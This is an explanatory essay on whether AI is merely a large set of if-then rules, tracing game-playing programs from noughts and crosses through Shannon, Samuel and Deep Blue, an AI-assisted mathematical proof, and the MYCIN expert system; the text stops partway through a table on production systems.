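# Is AI just a large set of if-then-else rules?

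## What the objection claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess or holding a conversation. Nearly all of these machines are computer programs, which are lists of instructions that a computer carries out. One of the most common instructions is the conditional, which makes the computer do one thing if a condition is true and another if it is false. A cash machine uses one when it compares the amount a customer requests with the account balance. A familiar objection holds that an AI system is only a very large number of conditionals.

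Programmers mostly make this objection as a joke. The meme in *A Humorous Take on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Decision Trees* shows a figure on a clifftop proudly declaring that "AI is just if-else statements" ("if-else" is how many programming languages write a conditional). Someone in the angry crowd below answers that decision trees are AI. A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in an answer, so the person replying more or less accepts the claim but denies that it is an insult. Other people have sincerely believed it. In *Has anyone else noticed that any topic related to AI*, a thread on the forum for the game engine Godot, one user recalls first thinking that AI was a single if-else script with millions of lines.

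Some people still make this objection in earnest. Exclusive IT's *There is no AI* (2025), a post on a small company's blog, argues that any programmer can write an IF-ELSE, that AI is essentially the same thing, and that it therefore contains no intelligence. It adds that investors have got worked up about nothing new. The argument needs a further premise, that nothing made of conditionals could be intelligent. People in the field may not accept this, since they have long applied the term AI to programs made of hand-written rules.

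Many people who don't program hold a similar view. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, weighted to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. They asked what happens when someone asks a tool like ChatGPT a question. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of the full dataset on Punya Mishra's blog, 45% thought that the tool looks up an exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a human in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the correct option, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%. On a question closer to the objection, how AI systems learn to write, 33% answered that programmers wrote down rules for it, and 39% gave the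 best answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text.

These figures don't measure belief in the objection itself, because no option described a program that tests a long series of conditions. Some answers to the ChatGPT question were surely guesses, since the four shares add up to 100%, with none for people who didn't know, and 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot. Fewer people may express such beliefs when asked open questions. Mertala and Fagerlund (2023), in *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence*, asked 195 pupils in 2021 to describe AI in their own words. Only 12 (6.2%) described a machine with pre-installed intelligence or knowledge, while 32 could explain neither what AI means nor how it works. The comparison is loose, because these were children and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

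These pictures also lead people to opposite conclusions. The programmer who sees a pile of if statements concludes that AI deserves less respect than it gets. Someone who pictures a database is likely to trust the answers too much, because they think the system retrieves verified facts and so have little reason to expect it to make things up. *How do people think AI works?* raises this concern.

### Four claims

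Not every program gets its behaviour from written rules. Tree search chooses a move by examining possible continuations and comparing where they lead, roughly as a chess player does when thinking "if I go there, she goes here". A neural network computes its output by repeated multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear functions. Training automatically adjusts some of the numbers used in this computation, called parameters, so that the outputs score better on a stated measure. ChatGPT runs on a network trained to predict text. *UW researchers answer common questions about language models like ChatGPT* (University of Washington, 2024) explains that training tweaks the numbers with each new bit of text, producing "a giant mathematical function" that is pretty good at predicting the next word.

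"It's just a lot of if-then rules" is ambiguous. It can mean that people wrote the rules that determine the system's behaviour. This authorship claim is about the system's history, so checking it requires finding out where the behaviour came from.

The execution claim is that a computer running an AI program spends most of its time testing conditions and branching on the results. An engineer could check this by watching the instructions execute, without knowing who wrote them or why.

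Someone might instead mean that the same behaviour could be written out as conditional rules, whatever the system runs. This equivalence claim is true if some list of rules would give the same output as the system for every input, even if the list is absurdly long and no one has ever written it.

The last claim, the explanation claim, is that a list of conditional rules best explains what the system does. It is the hardest of the four to settle, because which explanation is best depends partly on what the person asking wants to know. Still, some cases are clear. If a bank's program refuses a loan because the applicant's income was below a fixed threshold, the threshold rule is the explanation.

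Much of the confusion comes from proving one of these claims and then drawing a conclusion that depends on another. "It only does what somebody told it to do" depends on the claim about authorship, and "We could read the rules and see why it did that" depends on the claim about explanation. An argument that any computer program could in principle be rewritten as conditionals establishes only equivalence, so it supports neither conclusion.

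### Four programs that never lose at noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe in America) is small enough to work through completely. Two players take turns putting an X or an O in one of nine squares, X starts, and the first to fill one of the eight lines of three wins. The game is always a draw when neither side makes a mistake, so a programmer can write a program that never loses.

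Each of the nine squares on a tic-tac-toe board can hold X, O or nothing, which gives 19,683 arrangements. Most of them can't occur in a real game. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) counts 5,478 positions that can. The game is over in 958 of these, which leaves 4,520 in which a player still has to move.

Suppose four programs face the same position, in which X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and O is to move. The only safe replies are the four side squares. Taking a free corner loses, though it looks natural because it threatens to complete the other diagonal. X must block in the last corner, and the block creates a fork, giving X two open lines when O can stop only one. All four programs play the top side square.

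One of them uses an eight-rule list associated with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI, who used it in a program of 1972. The program goes down the list and plays the first rule that applies:

1. Complete a line and win.
2. Block a line that the opponent is about to complete.
3. Make a fork.
4. Prevent the opponent's fork.
5. Take the centre.
6. Take the corner opposite one that the opponent holds.
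7. Take any free corner.
8. Take any free side square.

In the trap, O has no line to complete, and its mark in the centre already blocks X's diagonal. With only one mark on the board, O can't create a fork in one move either. So rule 4 applies, and it has its own conditions. X could fork in either of the free corners, so O should make two in a row and force X to defend, provided that the defence doesn't itself create a fork. Only a side square meets these conditions. Here the objection is right in every sense, because people wrote the rules, the computer tests them one after another, and the rule that applied is also the reason for the move.

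The next program is a lookup table, a list that stores a ready answer for every possible input. It needs no understanding of lines or forks. Let an empty square count as 0, an X as 1 and an O as 2, number the squares from 1 to 9 (left to right, starting with the top row), and read the board as a number in base 3:

address = s₁ + 3·s₂ + 9·s₃ + … + 6,561·s₉

For the trap this comes to 1 + 2·81 + 6,561 = 6,724. The program reads the move stored at entry 6,724, "top middle", and plays it. Once it has the address, it needs only that one read from memory and doesn't need to test any conditions about the game. A programmer could also write the same table as 4,520 if statements (if the board is exactly this, play there), which is about as close as anyone could get to the pile in the joke. Both versions would play the same moves, but the execution claim would be true only of the if statements.

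The finished table may not show who or what chose its moves. A person could fill in all 4,520 entries by hand, but Nagar and Tan used a program that started from the empty board, went through every position and recorded the best moves. The two tables could be identical, yet the authorship claim would be true only of the handwritten one. In another case, the entries came from neither a person nor a calculation of best moves. In 1961 Donald Michie and Roger Chambers built a player out of 304 matchboxes, one for each layout of the board that it might face. It began with random moves, and adjustments after each game made losing moves rarer and winning ones more common.

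The table is a poor explanation. It records that O takes the top middle square in this position, but not why. Rotating the board a quarter turn puts the same trap at entry 900, which the table doesn't link to entry 6,724. Someone could memorize both entries and still fall for the trap in a different game.

A search program stores no moves. Its programmer writes down how the pieces may move, what counts as a win, and a procedure for comparing continuations, assuming both sides choose what is best for them. Nagar and Tan set out such a procedure in 34 lines, not counting a few helper routines. Six squares are free in the trap, so there are at most 720 ways to fill the rest of the board, and the program looks through them. The execution claim fits this program well, since the computer repeatedly checks whether a line is complete and whether its result beats the best one so far.

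The authorship claim is less clear. People wrote every instruction, and those instructions determine every move, but nobody wrote "in this position, take a side". The word "fork" may not even appear in the code. Someone who understands the program would say that O avoided the corner because X could then have forced a win, which X can't do after O takes a side square. That explains the move better than listing the conditionals that ran, most of which dealt with positions that never came up.

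The last program is a trained network. One method, which *New Evolutionary Computation Models and their Applications to Machine Learning* (2021) attributes to Chellapilla and Fogel, starts with 50 small networks whose parameters are set randomly between −0.5 and 0.5. Each has nine inputs for the squares, nine outputs, and one to ten units in a layer between them. Every network produces one randomly altered offspring, and each plays 32 games against a rule-based opponent. After 800 rounds, the best network played a perfect strategy, winning or drawing. Such a network with ten middle units has 199 parameters, far fewer than the table has entries.

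Nobody chose those 199 numbers, but people did choose the network's shape and how to score it, and they wrote the rules of the opponent it practised on. Human rules therefore shaped the result without being part of it. When the network faces the trap, the program mostly multiplies and adds, then makes a few comparisons to pick the free square with the highest output. In one sense the arithmetic fully explains why the top side square had the highest output, since anyone with the 199 numbers can redo the sum, but none of those numbers is labelled "fork".

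A network that plays well may have found something like the eight rules, but good moves alone don't show that it has. Nagar and Tan trained small language models (networks that predict text) on the game. The best of them chose a best move about 77% of the time in the games it completed, so it is not one of the programs that never lose. From its internal activity, the researchers could tell without error whose turn it was, but they found only weak signs of whether a block was needed or a win was certain. On pairs of boards that were rotations or mirror images of each other, with a single best move on each, the model chose matching moves in 60 to 63% of cases, while a player who followed the eight rules would match every time. In one game the model wrote that the board held two Os and one empty square, both false, and then played a best move, so its stated reasons did not explain how it chose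 that move. The study covered only small models and one game, and it tested only for concepts that the researchers thought to look for.

The equivalence claim holds for all four programs that never lose. Each gives a move in every position, so one could run it on all 4,520 positions and write down the results as if statements. This is as easy for the network as for the rule list, so the fact that a program can be rewritten this way doesn't distinguish the two.

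A list of rules can also get every case right without being a good explanation. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) reports results on a simpler task, recognising from a finished tic-tac-toe board whether X has won. One learning method found exactly the eight rules a person would give, one for each line, while the smallest perfect solution from a rival method needed 318. In a preliminary test, another perfectly accurate model had the usual rules for rows and columns, but its rule for each diagonal was that X has won if there is no O on it. This works on a finished board because O can't complete a line without a mark on both diagonals, so either X has already won or the board is full and the diagonal is all Xs. The same rule would wrongly classify an empty board as a win for X.

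## Lovelace's objection and programs that search, 1843 to 1997

A version of the objection is older than electronic computers. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would have taken its instructions from punched cards, but nobody ever finished building it. Ada Lovelace translated a French article about the engine and added long notes, which appeared in 1843 as *Notes by the Translator*. People still quote her remark in the last note that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

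Lovelace's objection is mostly a claim about authorship. She wrote that the engine could change its processes "on the occurrence of any specified contingency", so it would have had conditionals, but she didn't describe it as a pile of them. In an earlier note she points out that the engine could work out a formula that nobody had worked out before, as long as people knew the series of operations. Her example is the motion of the Moon. Astronomers had published rival calculations of about 295 numbers that describe it, and these agreed exactly on only 101. She expected the engine to do away with errors of calculation, and she thought it might even compose elaborate music if someone could express the rules of harmony in a suitable form.

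### Turing's replies

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, returned to the remark a century later in an essay on whether machines can think (Turing, 1950). He took up the version that a machine can never "take us by surprise" and answered that machines often surprised him, largely because he guessed what they would do instead of working it out properly.

That reply is easy to dismiss. In *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay defending Lovelace, Halpern imagines a magician who promises to make an elephant disappear. The audience is surprised when it vanishes but would be more surprised if it didn't, so their surprise is a poor guide to what happened on stage. Halpern also objects to Turing's suggestion that Lovelace may not have meant to rule out originality altogether. She plainly meant that the engine could do *only* what people know how to order, and Halpern is right on both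 points.

Turing had a better argument that doesn't depend on how anyone feels. He thought his critics assumed that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. People who assume this see no merit in working the consequences out. But someone can know every rule of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, and finding out would be a discovery.

Turing also considered machines that learn. He suggested that instead of programming an adult mind, people might write a simpler program, like a child's mind, and teach it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside. Turing saw that this could look paradoxical, because learning seems to change a machine's rules of operation, which are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed while learning changes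 other rules, which are more modest and temporary. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays in place while the laws made under it change. A programmer can therefore write every fixed instruction in a learning machine without writing the rules it learns.

Turing draws another distinction when he answers the argument that people can't be machines because no rulebook covers everything a person should do. He separates "rules of conduct" from "laws of behaviour". "Stop if you see red lights" is a rule of conduct, which a driver can know and act on. "If you pinch him he will squeak" is a law of behaviour. It is true of the man, but he doesn't consult it. Both are if-then sentences, so being able to describe what a system does in if-then sentences (the equivalence claim) doesn't show that the system follows rules somebody gave it.

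An observer also cannot always work out a program's rules from its behaviour, even when the rules are few and a person wrote them all. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to study its replies and predict the next one.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

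Board games soon made the debate more concrete. In the same year as Turing's essay, the American mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) based the proposal on minimax, a way of choosing a move by assuming that the opponent will make the best reply.

Suppose White has three possible moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The program tries all nine combinations and scores each resulting position with an evaluation function, a formula that does no further searching. Higher scores are better for White and worse for Black. The nine scores below are invented, but the results in the last column come from Shannon's own example.

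| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Result if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | +2, −7, −1 | −7 |
| C | −6, 0, +3 | −6 |

The program works backwards from the scores. Black will pick the lowest number in whichever row White chooses, so White should choose the row whose lowest number is highest. That is A, with +1. Move C could lead to +3, but only if Black blundered. In symbols:

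value = max over White's moves of (min over Black's replies of the score)

To look further ahead, the program repeats the process. It works out a value for each of the nine positions from the moves that could follow, and applies the formula only to the last position in each sequence of moves.

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move while scoring fewer positions. Suppose the program has finished with A, which guarantees White +1. It turns to B, where Black's first reply gives +2, so B might still be better. Black's second reply gives −7, so the program can drop B without scoring the third. Even if the third reply scored +100, Black would choose the −7 instead, and a score below −7 would only make B worse for White. With C, the first reply already gives −6, so the program skips the other two. It has scored six positions instead of nine, and still plays A.

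The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had tried C first, then B, then A, it would have had to score eight of the nine. In a bigger search, with 30 moves available at every turn and three turns for each side, plain minimax scores 30⁶ positions, or 729 million. If the program always tried the best move first, alpha-beta would need only 2 × 30³ − 1, or 53,999. No program has the best order beforehand, since it would then not need to search, but good guesses give part of the saving.

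The instruction that skips a branch is a conditional. If a move can't beat the best one found so far, the program stops examining it. The instruction contains nothing about chess and would work just as well in noughts and crosses.

### Chess and checkers

Noughts and crosses has few enough positions for a programmer to store an answer for each one instead of searching. Shannon considered the same idea for chess, a "dictionary" giving the correct move in every position, and rejected it because there are roughly 10⁴³ positions. A machine that wrote a billion entries a second would need about 3 × 10²⁶ years to fill it. Searching every game to its end is no more practical. Shannon estimated that there were 10¹²⁰ variations from the starting position, and that a machine checking one every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (He was being generous to the machine: the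 division gives more than 10¹⁰⁶.)

So the program has to stop early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon's sample evaluation function gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. A king counts 200, so that no other advantage could make up for losing it. Each side loses half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The function then subtracts the opponent's total from the player's. Shannon said that the half and the tenth were only his rough estimates. People wrote this part of the program, and they took much of it from what chess players already believed.

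The rest of the program is full of conditionals. Shannon assumed a computer with orders such as "C 291, 118, 345", which makes the machine compare the numbers in boxes 291 and 118, continue if the first is larger, and otherwise take its next order from box 345. To list a bishop's moves, the program steps along a diagonal. If the next square is empty, it records the move and continues. If an enemy piece is there, it records the capture and stops. If one of its own pieces is there, it stops without recording a move. The master program, which chooses the move, repeatedly compares two scores and discards one.

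None of these conditionals specifies the move to play in a given position. Rules that specify the move did exist for a small part of chess. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. Shannon remarks that this was relatively simple because one can write down explicit rules for good moves in that ending, but he knew of no comparable rules for the whole game.

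Shannon did not expect the plain version of his program to play well. Looking three moves ahead for each side would require about a billion evaluations, which would take more than 16 minutes a move even at a microsecond each. In an experiment he cited, a chess master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon therefore preferred a selective program that would follow forcing lines, such as checks and captures, and ignore most of the rest. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, selective programs were the most popular until the 1970s, when programs that examine nearly everything became stronger because of faster machines and better algorithms.

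Shannon thought that the chief weakness of such a machine was that it would not learn from its mistakes. As one remedy, he suggested a higher-level program that would change the numbers in the evaluation function according to the results of past games. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, did something close to this for checkers. His program combined minimax search with an evaluation function, much of which the program set for itself. It played against a copy of itself whose evaluation function stayed fixed. When the function's immediate score for a position differed from the score the program got by looking ahead, the program adjusted the function's weights to reduce the difference.

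*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reports that the program learned in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than its author. Samuel gave it the rules, a general sense of direction, and an incomplete, overlapping list of features that might matter. He did not tell it how much each feature should count, or whether it was good or bad. The authorship claim is only partly true of this program, because Samuel chose the features but the program set most of the weights by playing against a copy of itself.

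Samuel's checkers program won a much-publicised game against Robert Nealey in 1962. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* says Samuel's work gave the false impression that checkers was solved, which led researchers to neglect the game for over 25 years. But in the 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel wrote that the program still couldn't outplay checkers masters, even though alpha-beta and other kinds of pruning let it look much further ahead.

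### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ over six games. Slides on its design from the chip conference Hot Chips describe a computer with 30 nodes, each with 16 special chess chips, that examined 200 million positions a second on average. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, compares this with two a second for Kasparov. The speed varied with the type of position, so the designers' 2002 paper, by Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, gives a lower average of 126 million for the match itself.

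Deep Blue's evaluation function also contained far more chess knowledge than Shannon's formula. Its designers counted about 8,000 features in the function, and people had written them and set most of their values by hand. According to the slides, the aim was to include every evaluation term found in chess books, then add terms for every known weakness of chess computers. So the authorship claim is truer of Deep Blue than of Samuel's much older program. The difference also matters in law, because under European Commission guidelines, minimax chess programs that need no prior learning from data fall outside the legal definition of AI. In later programs, notably from 2016, trained networks took over the scoring.

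Even so, nobody had written down what Deep Blue should play in most of the positions it met. The features gave one position a slightly higher score than another, and the search compared millions of these scores. Deep Blue's designers did write its rules, but these were rules for searching and scoring, not the rule for each move that many people imagine in a program made of if statements.

The execution claim fits Deep Blue fairly well. Listing legal moves, comparing scores and cutting off branches all involve testing conditions. However, the evaluation also adds up many numbers, and Deep Blue did much of the testing in the wiring of its chips rather than in software. If the amount of search is fixed, the equivalence claim is true in principle, as it was for noughts and crosses, but the resulting list, like Shannon's dictionary, would be too large to store.

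A chess player who asks why Deep Blue moved a bishop wants to know which replies the machine predicted and why the alternatives scored worse. As with the noughts and crosses search program, a short line of moves explains this better than a record of the conditionals that ran, though here the line ends in a score instead of a finished game. The hand-written features help explain that score because each one represents something chess players can recognise.

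Halpern draws a different lesson from the match, arguing that Deep Blue did not really play chess. Chess tests human concentration, memory and the ability to recognise familiar situations, while the computer never tired and analysed each position from scratch. This is a fair argument against treating the victory as proof of a humanlike mind. Even so, the machine could clearly find good moves that its designers didn't know, since none of them could have beaten Kasparov.

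### What the designers ordered

A defender of Lovelace can accept all this and still argue that Deep Blue's designers knew how to order a search, and that every move followed from their instructions. They didn't need to know the moves in advance, just as a government can order a census without knowing the population.

Samuel made this case most firmly, even though he had already built a program that played checkers better than he did. The mathematician Wiener had warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines that learn might come up with strategies their programmers hadn't foreseen, too fast for the programmers to keep up. Samuel replied in the journal *Science* that a machine is not a genie and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He wrote that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's,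 or follow from them by rules the programmer specified (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*).

The skill of Samuel's program is consistent with Lovelace's remark, because Samuel put in the learning procedure that produced it. But if the consequences of an instruction count as part of what somebody "put in", then Euclid put in every theorem that follows from his axioms, including those nobody has proved yet. Read this way, Lovelace's remark is true of any program, but it no longer limits what a program can find.

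Shannon observed in 1950 that the designer of a chess program could, in principle, calculate the move it would make in any position, and so "in a sense" could play as well as the program. In practice the calculation would take far too long, and given equal time the machine might well play better. For the same reason, anyone responsible for such a program can know every instruction in it and still have to run it to find out what it will do.

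### From simple instructions to new results

People who raise the objection often add that because each instruction is trivial, a machine made only of such instructions can't produce anything new. *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website about the dangers of advanced AI, calls a similar inference a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must be like its parts. Ones and zeros can encode a picture of flowers, though no single digit looks like a flower. The page likewise compares calling an AI "just math" to calling a person "just biochemistry", and argues that biochemistry was enough for people to land on the Moon.

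The comparison shows that the inference is invalid. It doesn't show that any particular machine can do something new, and sometimes the parts do limit the whole. In Lovelace's example, Babbage's earlier Difference Engine could only add, in one fixed arrangement, so it could tabulate only a narrow class of formulas. The Analytical Engine's basic operations were just the four of ordinary arithmetic, yet she saw "no finite line of demarcation" around its powers. The great difference was that people could arrange its operations in any order, have it repeat them, and make its next step depend on a condition. Turing went further and wrote that, with enough storage and speed, it could have imitated any machine that works in separate steps. Conditionals are therefore part of what makes a computer versatile, so it is odd to cite them as a reason for thinking that it can't do much.

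Whether a machine can produce something new also depends on what counts as new. A winning checkers move may be new to the programmer but familiar to a master. An unsolved problem in mathematics is a stricter test, because nobody has the answer. A recent example comes from quantum computing. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could ever answer a yes-or-no question about a random string of bits with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. They showed that it can't if a certain statement about polynomials is true, but they couldn't prove the statement.

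It concerns how much a polynomial depends on each of its inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates this with a polynomial in four bits, each 0 or 1:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all 16 inputs. This comes to 0.25 for x₄, 0.02 each for x₁ and x₂, and 0.01 for x₃. If f is the probability that a quantum computer outputs yes, an ordinary computer should read x₄ first. Before it reads x₄, f could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Afterwards, f is between 0.1 and 0.4 if x₄ is 0, or between 0.6 and 0.9 if x₄ is 1.

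With larger polynomials, an ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the answer hardly depends on the rest. This fails if the influence is spread over so many bits that reading any one of them is almost useless. The conjecture was that this can't happen. If a polynomial of degree d varies appreciably, some bit must have an influence of at least one over a fixed power of d, however many bits there are. The degree is at most twice the number of looks the quantum computer takes, so the conjecture implies that the ordinary computer never needs exponentially more looks.

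The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture had been open since 2008, and an attempted solution in 2019 turned out to be wrong. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof. Its research system, running instances of a non-public model from the AI company Anthropic, completed the proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that human experts have read and understood the proof, and that it guarantees a bit with an influence of roughly 1/d⁶. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, explains that the theorem limits how often a computer must read its data, not how long the whole computation takes. Aaronson stresses that it does not affect the best-known quantum algorithms.

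This is a counterexample to the claim that a computer can produce nothing new. It also contradicts another part of Lovelace's remark, that the engine had no power of "anticipating any analytical relations or truths" and could only help with what people already knew. The system relied on a trained model rather than a hand-written evaluation function, so it isn't evidence about Deep Blue. But the model also ran on a computer that carries out sequences of simple instructions, many at a time, and the argument from simple parts was supposed to cover every such machine.

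A defender might reply that people chose the problem and built the system, and that the proof builds on earlier ideas from mathematicians including Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Four researchers had also settled a special case in August 2026. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the full conjecture given some more years, and he does not know how much PSI's own software contributed compared with Anthropic's model. All this affects who deserves the credit, but human mathematicians also work on problems that others posed and build on others' ideas. Turing made much the same point in 1950, when he asked who could be certain that their own original work had not just grown from a seed planted by teaching.

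## Expert systems built from if-then rules, 1965 to the early 1990s

An expert system is a program that draws conclusions from if-then rules, which programmers write down with the help of human experts. These rules state the conclusions themselves, while Deep Blue's rules were for searching and scoring. Expert systems fit the objection that AI is just a large set of if-then rules better than any other programs in the field's history. Researchers at Stanford University began work on the first one, DENDRAL, in 1965. It determined the structure of unknown chemical compounds from measurements of their fragments. Newell's *Foreword* to a book about MYCIN, a later Stanford system, calls it the "granddaddy of expert systems", though the laboratory that built both programs preferred to give DENDRAL the credit.

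If-then rules are much older than computers. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* mentions Babylonian tablets, catalogued by about 650 BC, that contain large sets of these rules. According to one rule, a man who accidentally treads on a lizard and kills it will defeat his adversary. Other rules predict what will happen to a patient based on the symptoms.

### MYCIN

MYCIN advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the cause. Van Melle prints one of its rules in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. Paraphrased, the rule is: if an organism is gram-negative (it doesn't keep a violet dye used to sort bacteria), is shaped like a rod and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it belongs to the group *Bacteroides*.

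The original system, the most famous if-then program in AI, had 200 such rules, and by 1978 it had almost 500. Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System* that a rule could at first have an "else" part, but the builders removed it because they seldom used it.

MYCIN used backward chaining, which means that it started from the conclusion it had to reach and worked back to the facts it needed. Van Melle's sample patient is a 55-year-old man whose blood sample has grown an unidentified organism. Slightly simplified, the reasoning goes like this:

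1. The starting rule recommends treatment if some organism requires it, so the program has to find out whether one does.
2. By another rule, an organism requires treatment if it is causing significant disease.
3. An organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule can work out where the sample came from, so the program asks. The doctor answers "blood", which is normally sterile.
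4. The program also needs the organism's identity. It asks for the laboratory's answer, and the doctor types "unknown". It then collects every rule that could help to identify the organism, including the one about *Bacteroides*.
5. That rule depends on the stain, so the program asks about it (negative), then about the shape (rod), and then needs to know about oxygen. If the organism turns out to need oxygen, the rule fails and the program tries the next one.

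In practice MYCIN asked some routine questions at the start, because doctors found the strictly logical order strange. After about 50 questions, it listed four likely bacteria and recommended gentamicin, which covered them all.

When the program asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering, and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. In one example, the program asks whether the laboratory added a certain enzyme to a blood sample. The answer helps to show whether an organism found in the sample is a contaminant, which helps determine whether it is causing disease and therefore needs treatment.

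This strongly supports the explanation claim, but as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* points out, MYCIN had no information with which to justify the rules themselves. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for young children because it can permanently stain developing teeth, but the rule didn't include that reason. A doctor who knew the reason could decide when to make an exception, for example if the child would otherwise die, but MYCIN could not.

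The authorship claim is literally true of MYCIN, since its builders gave each rule a space for its author's name. The execution claim is mostly true too, but the builders could not turn the final choice of drugs into rules, so they wrote an ordinary procedure for it. For some time, MYCIN could therefore explain its diagnoses but not its prescriptions.

### Certainty factors

The 0.6 in the *Bacteroides* rule is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors a and b, the combined factor is:

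a + b(1 − a)

With 0.6 and 0.5, this gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and the second closes half of it. The order doesn't matter, because 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.8.

MYCIN also reduced the strength of a conclusion when the facts behind it were doubtful. It multiplied the certainty of a rule's least certain condition by the rule's factor. In one of Shortliffe's examples, a rule with a factor of 0.8 has three conditions with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, so the conclusion gets a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If any condition had been at 0.2 or below, the program would have treated it as false and skipped the rule. Unlike ordinary if statements, MYCIN's rules could build up evidence for several competing answers at once.

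The factors aren't probabilities, although they look like them. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that many of them combine how likely something is with how dangerous it would be to ignore. For instance, the rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) later showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the way the program combined them. The builders knew about many of the theoretical problems, but kept the method because the program's decisions were good and didn't depend much on the exact numbers.

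### Testing MYCIN against doctors

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested those decisions on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A doctor who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose the cases from hospital records. Five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, a more junior specialist, a hospital resident and a medical student each read the same written summaries and recommended treatment. They could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. The researchers added MYCIN's recommendations to theirs, along with the treatment the patients had actually received.

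Eight outside specialists then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the judge considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable cause, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
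| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 0 or 1 each |
| Junior specialist | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, and ten cases are too few to show that it was better. It is safer to conclude that it performed about as well as specialists on this task. The low scores also reflect how much the judges disagreed. In one case, four judges chose penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's answer unacceptable.

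The test also left out part of a doctor's job, because someone had already examined each patient and recorded the important findings. MYCIN's builders had planned to try it on hospital wards, but according to *Major Lessons from This Work* they never did, and they stopped developing its medical rules in 1978.

### Rules without a fixed order

MYCIN belongs to a broad family of programs called production systems. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, divide such a system into a set of rules, a store of current facts (often called working memory) and an interpreter, which applies the rules to the facts. In the standard design, the interpreter repeatedly finds the rules whose conditions match the facts, selects one, and carries out its action, which usually changes the facts.

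Suppose a program has to complete an order for a computer, using three invented rules:

- **A:** If there is a cabinet without a power supply, add a power supply.
- **B:** If there is a disk drive without a controller, add a controller.
- **C:** If there is a controller without a cable, add a cable.

Someone enters a cabinet into the program and then a disk drive. More than one rule may match, so the interpreter needs a conflict-resolution policy for choosing between them. *Pattern-directed Inference Systems*, a set of lecture slides, lists several. This program uses a common one, preferring the rule that matches the newest fact.

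| Cycle | Working memory, oldest fact first | Rules that match | Rule selected | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cabinet, disk drive | A and B | B | add a controller |
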